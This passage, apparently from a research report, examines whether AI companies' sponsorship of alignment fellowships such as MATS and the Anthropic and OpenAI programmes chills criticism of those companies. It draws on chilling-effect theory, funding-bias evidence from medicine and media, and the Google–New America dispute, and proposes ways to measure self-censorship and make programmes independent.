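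AI companies also hire people from these programmes. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but does not break this figure down by employer. It tells applicants to its Anthropic stream that people there often end up at Redwood Research or the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who joined MATS hoping for a job at Anthropic or OpenAI would have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies even if neither had ever funded MATS.

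MATS has some protections that the companies' own fellowships lack. It has seven tracks, including policy and governance, and some of its mentors come from nonprofits and from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. A fellow who wants to write about a developer's conduct can therefore look for a supervisor who doesn't work for one, which fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI can't do. MATS also publishes its conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies and lets fellows send messages that only its board can read. But its FAQ doesn't cover confidentiality, review before publication or ownership of results, so fellows in a company's stream would have to ask their mentor what the company expects.

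The donations page therefore understates how much MATS depends on AI companies. The companies give it almost no cash, but they supply many of its mentors, some of the models and much of the employment its fellows hope for. MATS could run its next cohort as planned without any of the listed company gifts, but losing the company mentors would change what many fellows work on and whom they meet. The table compares MATS with the two company fellowships on each kind of support.

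| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal home | Anthropic, with Constellation as recruiting partner and Berkeley host | OpenAI, with workspace and support from Constellation | Its own American charity and British company |
| Payroll | An unnamed outside employer in the US in 2025; no employer named in 2026 | Not published | Pays fellows a grant instead of a wage |
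| Cash | From Anthropic; $3,850 a week in the US | From OpenAI; reportedly $3,850 a week | About 96% from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025; $1,600 a week, plus housing and meals |
| Models and computing | About $15,000 a month | Credits for OpenAI's models; reportedly up to about $15,000 a month in all | $24,000 over 12 weeks; some credits from developers |
| Mentors | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff | Staff of developers, nonprofits and a government institute |
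| Later jobs | 25–50% of earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from Anthropic | No results yet | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field; no figures by employer |

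## How could sponsorship keep people from criticising the sponsor?

Participants in a training programme may say little against the company that sponsors it for three reasons. Some have criticisms but keep them to themselves (silence). Some critics never get into the programme (selection). And some participants come to think better of the company (persuasion), which isn't chilling if they sincerely agree with it. An outsider can't easily tell these apart, because in each case people who know the company well say little against it.

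### Why people keep quiet without a threat

American lawyers still treat Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) as the leading account of chilling effects. In this account, someone who knows that what they want to say is lawful may still decide not to risk saying it, because courts make mistakes and a legal defence is expensive. A participant in a sponsored course can reason the same way. They may trust the company's leaders to tolerate fair criticism but still worry that a recruiter will mistake it for disloyalty.

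Schauer regarded this as a branch of decision theory, the study of how people choose when they are unsure of the results. In its simplest form, a person speaks if

V > p × C

where V is the value they place on speaking, p is the probability they give to a penalty, and C is what the penalty would cost them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fellow thinks they have a 35% chance of a job offer from the company that runs their fellowship (within the range Anthropic reports for its past cohorts), and that a critical post would lower this to 30%. The job is worth $200,000 more to them than their best alternative, counting several years' pay and whatever else they like about it. So p is 5%, C is $200,000, and the expected cost of the post is $10,000. The post would make no difference to the result in 95 cases out of 100, but the fellow still has a good reason to delete it unless speaking out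 is worth more than $10,000 to them.

Doubling p deters people as much as doubling C, but p is much harder to estimate. A fellow can ask around about salaries, but no company publishes how often it rejects its critics. Suppose the post would actually lower the fellow's chances by one percentage point, at an expected cost of $2,000. Everyone who values speaking at between $2,000 and $10,000 then stays silent by mistake. Because they never publish, they never discover the mistake, and the company may not know that anyone is afraid of it.

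Fellows may also not know what kind of criticism the company minds. If they knew that it tolerated technical criticism but resented remarks about its chief executive, they could write freely about the technology, but without knowing this they are safest avoiding both subjects. Legal economists similarly predict that people facing an unclear law will do more than it requires to be safe.

In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) argues that it is probably time to abandon Schauer's theory. Decades of research in psychology and criminology suggest that people seldom weigh costs and benefits as that theory assumes, often don't know the law, and respond only weakly to legal penalties. In Penney's theory, a chilling effect is mainly an act of conformity, in which people who are unsure how to act look at what others do and follow them.

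In one of the experiments behind this theory, from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light only seemed to move, so people on their own gave widely varying answers. When they answered aloud in groups of three, they converged on a shared figure, and they kept to it when Sherif tested them alone again. Penney also discusses the ranchers of Shasta County, California, who settled disputes over straying cattle by local custom and ignored their legal rights, partly because they feared gossip. Alignment research is also a small community, and a newcomer who has never seen a colleague criticise the sponsor may conclude that people there don't do it.

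Much of the evidence against Schauer comes from studies of crime. A fellow with a draft post has days to think about it and knows a good deal about the job at stake, so fellows probably calculate more than burglars do. Penney accepts that deterrence still matters when a threat is aimed at particular people. The two theories differ most over what would help. If fellows calculate, a believable promise not to penalise critics should make them more outspoken, but if they conform, the promise will do little until they see somebody rely on it.

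### Who holds back, and what they fear

Contract terms can restrain anyone who signs them, including the organisers. A confidentiality clause forbids people to reveal certain facts. A review clause requires them to show the company a paper before publishing it. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company. People who break these terms may be sued or lose their stipend. This mechanism is the easiest to check, because an observer with a copy of the contract could read the restriction.

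A confidentiality clause chills criticism only when people withhold more than it requires. For instance, someone might hear something in a meeting, later read it in a newspaper, and still not repeat it because they can't tell whether they're allowed to.

Review can also stop a project before it starts. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee, anonymous for fear of professional retaliation, described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should put time into the work. Counting blocked papers would therefore underestimate the effect. This account comes from an employee, but a fellow who writes a paper with an employee could face the same reviewers.

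The hope of a place, a reference or a job affects many more people because it starts when they apply, as Omega pointed out. According to Transformer, MATS received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier and was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. If this hope strongly discourages criticism, we would expect most critics to be people with secure jobs elsewhere, anonymous writers, and former fellows whom the company has already hired or turned down.

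*Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, describes a similar fear of funders. The author had moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong and kept hearing that people were holding back criticism to avoid annoying an important funder. The author thought they overestimated the risk, but admitted to having less to lose than many of them, as a mid-career software engineer who could go back to industry and had friends and family in Los Angeles who would be glad of it. This is second-hand evidence from someone who was surprised by the fear and didn't share it.

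*Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, compares two US Supreme Court cases about fear of the government. The Court dismissed the case of people who said that the Army's surveillance of protest groups inhibited them, because a "subjective chill" was not enough. But it heard the case of someone who wanted to show foreign films that the government had labelled "political propaganda", and who expected the label to damage their reputation and career. By that standard, a fellow who might lose a particular job has a stronger complaint than one who feels vaguely uneasy. *Chill* objects that people censor themselves in both cases, and the same objection applies to a training programme.

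Gratitude can keep people from criticising a sponsor even when they do not fear punishment. A newcomer will not want to embarrass a mentor who has given them several hours a week for months and helped them publish their first paper. The ties are often personal too. Transformer reports that almost every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a leading developer. Speaking out then has a small but nearly certain personal downside, since the mentor will read the post and may be hurt, and a company's promise not to retaliate does not change that.

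A grateful participant might criticise the sponsor in private, write about the industry in general or soften the wording. An observer would therefore see mild criticism more often than silence. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, notes that people who fear government punishment express themselves differently as well as less. Raising a problem privately with a mentor may fix it faster than a public post would, but applicants and regulators learn nothing from the private conversation.

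Organisers may hold back criticism to protect the programme. They want rooms, salaries and mentors for next year, and they may sincerely believe that the course does more good than one awkward lecture would. A director who leaves a critic off the list of speakers, or steers someone away from a project on the sponsor's safety record, changes what the whole cohort hears. Participants can't tell that a critic was never invited. A single omission proves little, so an observer would have to compare several years of speakers and projects, preferably with those of a similar course without a company sponsor.

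### When nobody is holding back

Selection can produce a cohort that is friendly to the sponsor even when everyone in it speaks their mind. Interviewers from the company may favour applicants who admire it, without meaning to exclude critics, because enthusiasm is easy to mistake for motivation. Some critics will not apply at all. Participants would then already like the sponsor on the first day.

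A commenter on *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* said that a prominent effective altruist organisation had immediately and openly rejected their application because the commenter was not convinced of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The commenter thought this perfectly fair, and an employer may reasonably want staff who share its aims. The same rule would be worse for a course, where people come to learn and may change their minds in either direction.

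Mentors also influence criticism because participants usually choose from the topics mentors offer. The result would be many papers on the mentors' own interests and few on how the company behaves. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers, according to Transformer. Other researchers would dispute that. Professors also pass on their favourite topics, but they usually have less reason to prefer topics that avoid scrutinising a particular company's decisions.

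Finally, some newcomers don't criticise the sponsor because they never hear the case against it, as Omega feared would happen with Conjecture. An observer could distinguish them from participants who are afraid to speak by using an anonymous survey at the end of the course to ask for the best argument against the sponsor's approach to safety. Anonymity could help frightened participants answer, but it wouldn't help those who had never heard the argument.

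### Telling silence from agreement

Silence shows up as a difference between what people say in private and in public. In a Pew Research Center survey that Penney cites, 86% of respondents were willing to discuss Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them there. The gap is large, though people may have had other reasons not to post, such as finding social media a poor place for an argument.

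A programme could look for the same gap by surveying participants anonymously about the sponsor at the start and at the end. If the answers at the end are much harsher than anything participants publish, some of them are probably holding back. If the answers are friendly from the first day, selection is the likelier explanation for the lack of public criticism, and if they become friendlier during the course, persuasion is likelier. With thirty participants the sample would be small, and some people would doubt that the survey was anonymous.

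Persuasion may be a good result, since a newcomer who thinks a company's safety team is a public-relations exercise may find that it does serious work. Persuasion is a concern when people change their minds after hearing only one side.

A fellow who keeps an objection quiet for four months, among people who don't share it, might also eventually stop believing it. Psychologists distinguish public conformity, where people go along with a group in its presence, from private conformity, where they still do so on their own. Sherif's participants showed both. Once the fellow had stopped believing the objection, a promise to protect critics would come too late to bring it out.

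### What everyone else loses

A critic bears the whole cost of speaking, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fellow's post would help 500 applicants judge the company and would be worth $100 to each, or $50,000 in all. The fellow values speaking at $3,000 and expects it to cost $10,000. Keeping quiet leaves the fellow $7,000 better off, but the applicants lose $50,000. Together they would happily pay for the warning, but they don't know it exists.

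Similarly, *Chill* recounts that the US Supreme Court lets even an undeserving litigant challenge a law that restricts too much speech, partly because society loses what the silenced people would have said.

This calculation holds only if the criticism is accurate and new. A false accusation would mislead the applicants and harm the company, and the tenth post to make the same point would add little. But ten people with the same objection may each wait for someone else to publish it. In the dispute over Conjecture, one commenter had considered writing a critical post but no longer saw a need after Omega published one.

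Seeing what happens to one critic can change what other fellows expect. The fellow in the example might have estimated the 5-point fall by assuming a 25% chance that the company holds criticism against people and that, if it does, a critic's chance of an offer drops from 35% to 15%. A quarter of that 20-point drop is 5 points. Another fellow then publishes a critical post under their own name, and the whole cohort sees whether the company hires them. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to these invented figures.

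| What the cohort has seen | Believed chance that the company penalises critics | Expected fall in the chance of an offer | Expected cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic yet | 25% | 5 points | $10,000 |
| A critic who got an offer | 12.5% | 2.5 points | $5,000 |
| A critic who got no offer | About 30% | About 6 points | About $12,000 |

If the company hires one critic, the expected cost of speaking out falls from $10,000 to $5,000, so it becomes worthwhile for anyone who values speaking at an amount between the two. If some of those people speak and the company hires them too, the expected cost falls further. If a critic gets no offer, the expected cost rises only slightly, because most fellows get no offer anyway. A critic who never applies and goes back to a well-paid job elsewhere gives the others almost no evidence of how the company treats critics.

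A rejection is much more informative when the funder explains it. The commenter whom the effective altruist organisation turned down had thought that people who feared for their jobs and grants were irrational, but decided after the rejection that they were closer to the truth. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* argues that critics should speak up even if it costs them a grant, because others can respond to an intolerant funder only if they see both the criticism and the refusal. Others do need that information, but people with little money would bear the financial loss of providing it.

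### What sponsorship adds

Training also creates critics. Someone who has spent months testing models can spot a weak safety evaluation that a beginner would accept, and readers take a published researcher more seriously. Suppose that 4 out of 100 newcomers could write competent criticism of the sponsor without a course, and that all 4 would. After a sponsored course 30 could, but half of them hold back. The public still hears from 15 critics, nearly four times as many as without the course. An independent host might have produced 30 willing critics, so how much criticism is lost depends on whether such a host was available.

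The sponsor may also want criticism. A company that means to build safe models benefits from learning about flaws early, and Anthropic promotes its fellows' unflattering results about its own models. But people within a company want different things. Transformer reported that most comments from outside OpenAI's research team were about how a paper would look, and a former researcher said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A mentor may sincerely invite criticism but have no control over who later reads it or who gets hired.

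People depend on the large developers for jobs whether or not those companies sponsor anything, as at MATS, and this is the strongest objection to the argument. But a company's own programme does give its participants more to lose. An outsider with a 2% chance of an offer can lose at most 2 percentage points by publishing a critical post, which is $4,000 if the job is worth the same $200,000. A fellow with a 35% chance can lose up to $70,000. Some fellows were strong candidates before they arrived, but the rest owe most of that chance to the fellowship itself. The company also knows its fellows by name. Its recruiters may never notice an outsider's post, while a mentor will certainly notice a fellow's, and Penney argues that threats chill people more when they are personal.

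Both effects come from mentoring and hiring, so a fellow in a company's stream at MATS is exposed to them even though MATS is an independent charity. They were probably weaker at Conjecture, which was small and could have hired only a handful of the participants.

Providing a legal home and a payroll gives the sponsor power mainly over the organisers. Participants leave after a few months, but the director's salary, the classroom and next year's course all depend on the sponsor's continued goodwill. Penney, citing the historian Quentin Skinner, mentions some seventeenth-century English writers who held that people lose some of their freedom merely by knowing that they live under someone's arbitrary power, even if that person never uses it. A director whose sponsor can close the course is in much the same position, and the director decides which critics thirty newcomers will hear.

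## What evidence is there that funders silence criticism?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of self-censorship among participants in alignment programmes, or among AI safety researchers in general. The closest recent work is *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics. Some worried about the influence of commercially motivated companies on research, and others about the rigour and neutrality of companies' own research. These are opinions about the field, so we can't tell from them whether the interviewees had ever held back criticism themselves.

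Some of the evidence is anecdotal, such as Omega's decision to stay anonymous. Better evidence comes from fields where companies have long paid the people who judge their products. Most of it concerns what researchers and journalists published, and published work can favour a funder even if nobody has withheld criticism.

### Findings that favour the funder

Medicine has the most evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. It drew on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independently funded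 studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as carefully as other studies did, and were better at hiding who was getting which treatment, so the usual signs of a badly run trial did not explain the bias. It probably enters elsewhere, perhaps when the company chooses which rival drug to test against or which trials to publish. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results, though only six papers measured this. This finding is the closest to a chilling effect, because it suggests that some authors described unfavourable data too kindly.

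A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the company's product in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies may have paid the whole cost when they were most confident in the product, so the gap needn't come from pressure on the researchers.

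Funding probably affects alignment research in the same direction as it affects drug trials, but the size of the effect may differ. Funding is associated with the findings of drug trials even though they have protocols, statisticians and regulators, and a fellow writing a blog post has none of these safeguards. However, an AI developer has less reason to interfere than a drug company does, because a fellow's paper rarely reduces the developer's sales, whereas a drug company can lose a product if a trial goes badly.

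Newspapers offer a cleaner test, because researchers can list the bad news that each paper could have printed. Beattie and colleagues, in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, examined how US newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. The papers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Readers want to know if their car is dangerous, so the thinner coverage suggests that the papers took their advertisers' wishes into account.

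The study doesn't show that any carmaker complained. An editor may have moved a story to a back page without being asked, and the reporter may never have known why. The director of a training programme is the closest equivalent to that editor. We can infer less about the participants from this result, because they don't have to balance a budget.

### Direct pressure on researchers

In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers from 208 published trials of ways to change health behaviour, such as diet, exercise and smoking, to ask whether a funder had interfered with their work. They received answers about half of the trials. The survey listed seven kinds of interference, including asking for different conclusions, delaying publication until after an election and trying to discredit the research team.

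Of the 98 authors who answered these questions, 18 (18%) had experienced at least one kind of interference. The most common, reported by nine, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable. The true share could be as low as 9% if no nonrespondents had experienced interference, or as high as 59% if all of them had. The researchers think 18% is too low. They found authors through published papers, so they missed trials that funders had kept entirely unpublished, and some authors may have feared repercussions even in a confidential survey.

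No author with only industry or philanthropic funding reported interference. McCrabb had expected more reports from industry-funded researchers, and told Ross, in *Government funders ‘suppressing health research’*, that they might have experienced kinds of suppression the survey didn't ask about. The sample may also have been too small. Authors with other kinds of funding made up at least two thirds of it, so industry can have funded only a modest number of trials. If it funded ten, and companies interfered with a quarter of all industry-funded trials, a survey would still find no cases about one time in 18.

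Half of the 18 reports came from trials funded by government agencies whose main job was not research. Such an agency may run the programme that the trial is testing, which gives it a stake in the result. Replacing a company with a government body or a charity therefore wouldn't remove the problem if the new funder also had something to lose from the findings. A developer has the same kind of stake when a fellow tests its models.

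McCrabb and colleagues also describe a survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists. About 34% of those in government and 30% of those in industry reported suppression, mostly of internal communication and comments to the media, compared with 5% of those at universities. In Canada, 24% of federal government scientists said someone had asked them to leave findings out of a report in the previous five years. These people answered to an employer as well as a funder, so they are more comparable to a programme's salaried staff than to its visiting fellows.

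Newcomers may also be bound by terms that someone else accepted. An article in The Conversation describes an early-career academic, advised by its author, who could not publish the results of a clinical trial because of a funding contract the academic's supervisor had signed. A doctoral student had a similar problem because the supervisor's agreement with a company barred publication of anything the company considered commercially confidential. Two cases don't show how common this is, but a fellow who joins a mentor's project could likewise be bound by terms they have not seen.

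### Google and New America

The best-documented dispute about a funder and its critics took place in 2017 at New America, a Washington think tank that housed Open Markets, a programme led by Barry Lynn that campaigned against monopolies. According to The Intercept (2017), New America had received $21 million over the years from Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Open Markets was in much the same position as a course under comprehensive sponsorship, because New America could dismiss Lynn.

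The tension began at least a year earlier. In June 2016 Open Markets held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren warned about monopolies. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked why nobody had alerted the company. Lynn replied that colleagues had known about the event and that Open Markets did not normally notify companies. Slaughter answered, "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others", and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google.

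Warren had first planned to give the speech at New America's annual conference, but Lynn had already discouraged this because it might cause discomfort at a high level. Even one of Google's most persistent critics had moved a speech to a less prominent event. Outsiders know about this only because journalists obtained the emails.

In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the decision. The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained to Slaughter. The statement disappeared from New America's website and reappeared a few hours later, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Google Critic Ousted From New America*. A couple of days later, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. New America dismissed Lynn on 30 August, the day the Times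 published its story.

New America denied that Google had any part in the expulsion. In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for it "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's repeated refusal to meet the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality. She added that Google had known Open Markets' position for years and that New America had spent two months trying to turn the programme into an independent organisation. Schmidt also denied any connection, according to Farrell's *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee*. In *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (Hackett, 2017), a Google spokesperson said the company respected the independence and personnel decisions of the groups it funded and would continue to fund New America.

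Lynn gave a different account in emails. He wrote that he had understood from the June conversation that Google's reaction to the statement was the reason, and he denied behaving unprofessionally. Slaughter replied that Lynn's behaviour had troubled colleagues for over a year.

The published emails don't settle the matter. Slaughter's strongest point is that New America had housed Open Markets for more than ten years while taking money from Google and Schmidt, which is hard to explain if the donations had bought silence. The timing and the earlier email about funding support Lynn's account. The two explanations overlap, because Slaughter objected in 2016 partly because Lynn had not warned a donor about an event it might dislike. A think tank is more likely to treat that as bad manners when it needs the donor's money.

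The dispute may have made other people at New America more careful even if Slaughter's account is accurate. New America had more than 200 employees, and word of Schmidt's displeasure spread among them before Lynn was told to leave. Some worried that Google would stop its funding, and others doubted that the think tank could be independent if it had to avoid offending donors. Nobody measured whether employees wrote differently afterwards. Lynn's team began setting up its own nonprofit and promised to keep campaigning against Google, so it wasn't silenced.

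Open Markets claimed that such pressure was common among Washington think tanks and that the only unusual thing was that Google "got caught". That may be true, but a single case isn't enough to show it. A course housed by an AI company would be more exposed than Open Markets in one respect, because the company could dismiss a critic directly, whereas Google could act against one only through New America's management.

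### Company ties in technology research

AI and social media companies control much of the data, computing power and money that outside researchers need. Three recent studies have counted the resulting ties between researchers and companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. It used public records to identify authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written papers with their staff within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked for company affiliations in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025)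 searched the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding.

| Study | Papers | Share with a company tie | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 on social media | 49% | 20% showed a tie somewhere in the paper; 13% declared a competing interest |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language processing, 2000–2024 | 28% had a company-affiliated author; over a third in 2024 | Affiliations are printed on the paper; the field's main association requires no conflict statement |
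| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 from AI conferences, 1998–2022 | 10% had company funding in 2018–2022 | Counts only funding that authors acknowledged |

Of the three studies, only the social media study can show how much authors leave out. Fewer than half of the papers with a tie disclosed it. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the researchers could find in public records. The authors were not necessarily hiding anything, because a scientist who once wrote a paper with someone at Microsoft may not consider that a competing interest. The search also missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

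Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, but the top tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company support, and almost all authors with six or more of these papers had a tie. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with recent company ties, and none of the papers disclosed this. A young researcher who criticised a platform might therefore be submitting the paper to an editor who had taken that platform's money. The study's researchers also declared ties, including a $50,000 Meta grant that named one of them but from which he received no money, and Microsoft funding for the centre where two of them work.

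Older figures for AI are similar. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study that found that 59% of papers on ethics and society in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. In their own data, the share of conference papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures all predate the programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI now run, so they describe the field those programmes grew out of rather than its present state.

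Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that researchers with company ties were over-represented in work on why people share misinformation, which tends to focus on users. They were scarce in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, where a researcher is more likely to find that the product does harm. A company tie isn't evidence that a researcher kept silent, and the study can't show whether company money changed researchers' interests or went to people whose interests already suited the companies.

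Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call the second possibility "industrial selection". A company funds sincere scientists whose methods tend to produce results it likes, without interfering in their work. The funding helps them publish and win promotion, so their approach spreads. Nobody has to suppress a finding or lie. Coca-Cola, for example, funded a good deal of research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The link is real, but the research draws attention away from sugar.

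Researchers can also reach welcome results through choices that look technical. When Meta's researchers studied whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted a result if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten. Teams that worked with Meta on the 2020 US election applied a stricter test, which corrects for asking many questions at once. In their study, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump. Chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in fifty, but they did not count it as an effect because it failed the corrected test. The stricter test is good practice, and the complaint is that the possible benefits to well-being did not have to pass it.

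Funders with nothing to sell can narrow a field too. CHIRON's *“Soft” Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives the example of post-traumatic stress disorder. Early research relied mainly on money from the US Veterans Administration and the National Institute of Mental Health, and doctors came to see it as a disorder of Vietnam veterans. Researchers paid proper attention to survivors of sexual violence only once the money came from more sources.

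This matters for alignment because companies like to fund it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that corporate safety research tends to concentrate on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. A company-sponsored alignment course could narrow its graduates' work in the same way. Many people in the field would reply that alignment is the most important problem and that companies are right to fund it.

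Companies sometimes suppress research, at least by their own staff. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues report that four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden evidence of risks to children who used its virtual-reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Such cases become public mainly when somebody leaks documents, which fellows without access to a company's internal systems can rarely do.

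### Why silence is hard to measure

Suppose that 100 participants in a company-sponsored course publish two criticisms of the company, while 100 participants in an independent course publish six. Four people in the sponsored course may have kept quiet, but the course may instead have enrolled fewer critics or persuaded some of them to change their views. The gap could also be due to chance. In groups this small, a difference of that size would occur fairly often even if the participants in both courses were equally outspoken.

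Unwritten criticism leaves no record, so researchers can't tell how much is missing. The newspaper study avoided this problem because recalls are public. Trial researchers can now do something similar with registers, which include trials that began but were never published, but there is no register of deleted blog posts.

A funder that silences its critics more completely also leaves less evidence of having done so. If a company frightens nine critics out of ten, the tenth may publish a post describing the pressure, but if it frightens all ten, the record looks the same as for a company that everyone admires. The public cases come from people who spoke up anyway, such as Lynn, and are probably the least typical.

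Asking participants whether they censored themselves provides only limited evidence. Those in a small programme may under-report self-censorship because they rightly doubt that their answers are anonymous, since a research area, home country and start date can be enough to identify someone. People who dislike the company may over-report it, saying they censored themselves when they simply never got round to writing anything.

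### Studies that could detect it

A good study would compare what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names. It would divide participants at random. Half would answer anonymously, and the other half would know that the organisers and the sponsor would see their names and answers. Asking each participant both ways would be simpler, but people remember their first answer and try to be consistent. A university with no link to the sponsor should hold the anonymous answers.

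The survey should also ask about a developer that doesn't sponsor the course, because people are more polite about everyone when they sign their names. These invented results show the share of participants who agree that a company's safety testing is inadequate:

| | Anonymous | By name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| Another developer | 42% | 36% | 6 points |

Ordinary politeness accounts for about 6 points, so the other 12 would be the effect of sponsorship. Honest agreement can't explain those 12 points, because random assignment makes the two halves equally critical on average. The study would miss critics who never applied and participants whom the course had already persuaded.

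The study would need nearly 1,000 participants for a good chance of detecting a 12-point difference, or somewhat fewer if people who criticise one developer tend to criticise the others. With 200 participants, the margin of error would be about 18 points either way, so the study could easily miss the difference. Even a MATS cohort is far smaller than 1,000, so researchers would have to combine several programmes or collect answers for years. A smaller study could still detect a very large effect.

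Some participants won't trust any promise of anonymity, but social scientists have a method for this called a list experiment. Half the participants see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed projects since I arrived", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have held back a criticism of the sponsor". If the first half average 1.8 and the second half 2.05, about 25% have held back a criticism, and nobody can tell who. With 100 people in each half, the margin of error would be nearly 30 percentage points, so the method suits a survey of the whole field better than one cohort.

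Researchers could also compare criticism before and after a programme changes sponsor. Suppose that participants publish three criticisms of their host per 100 people while a company houses the course, and eight of that company after the course moves to a charity. Over the same period, their criticisms of other developers rise from nine to ten per 100. Criticism of the former host has risen by four more than criticism of other developers, and the move may account for the difference. Someone could try this now with MATS, which no longer relies on a company to house its London programme, because many of its participants' posts are still online. However, the numbers would be small, and a company often changes in other ways at about the time it stops hosting a course. A programme might also leave because the company had begun to behave badly, in which case criticism would have risen anyway.

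Researchers could also follow individuals. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing scientists' publications before and after they join a company. For fellows, the most useful comparison would be before and after they accept a secure job elsewhere, because they then no longer need the company's good opinion. If hope of a job at the company had kept them quiet, they should soon become more critical. Fellows whom the company rejects would make a poorer test, since they may criticise it out of resentment.

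A study could deal with selection by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have held similar opinions when they applied, so a later difference in how they write about the sponsor would probably be due to the programme. The comparison would still understate the chilling effect if unsuccessful applicants also stayed polite because they planned to reapply.

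The car-recall method may be the easiest to copy, because it needs no cooperation from the sponsor or the participants. Independent researchers would list publicly known lapses at several developers, such as a missed safety commitment or a late safety report, and rate how serious each one was. They would count how often participants in each programme wrote about each lapse. If participants in two rival companies' programmes wrote freely about the other company's lapses but ignored equally serious ones at their own sponsor, differences in the companies' conduct could not explain the pattern. Differences in who applied or was accepted still could, so the researchers would also need to read what participants had written before they applied.

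## Does a separate legal body make a programme independent?

Organisers who want to separate a programme from its developer can do so before there is better evidence of self-censorship. They can make it a ring-fenced unit inside the company, move it to a neutral charity that acts as sponsor, or set up a new charity or non-profit company. How much independence they gain depends on who appoints the board, controls the bank account, hires and dismisses staff, owns the name and curriculum, and can close the programme.

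### Three ways out

A ring-fenced unit has its own budget and manager, and perhaps a separate bank account and some outside advisers. It is the quickest arrangement to set up because it doesn't require a new legal body. But in law the unit is still part of the company, which signs the employment contracts and holds the account in its own name. If the company fails, its creditors may be able to claim the programme's money, unless the grant agreement puts that money in trust.

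A company that promises not to interfere with its own training unit is making a promise to itself, so the unit can't sue if the company breaks it. The promise is stronger in the grant agreement, where the foundation can enforce it. The agreement could, for example, require the foundation's consent before the company replaces the director.

Under comprehensive sponsorship, a neutral charity has as much power over the programme as the company had, but it has no AI products to protect. At the usual fee of 10–15%, it would keep £40,000–60,000 of a £400,000 grant. Such charities are common in AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), in a list of grants from late 2023, named Ashgro as the receiving charity for Timaeus, a research group, and Epistea for PIBBSS, another training programme.

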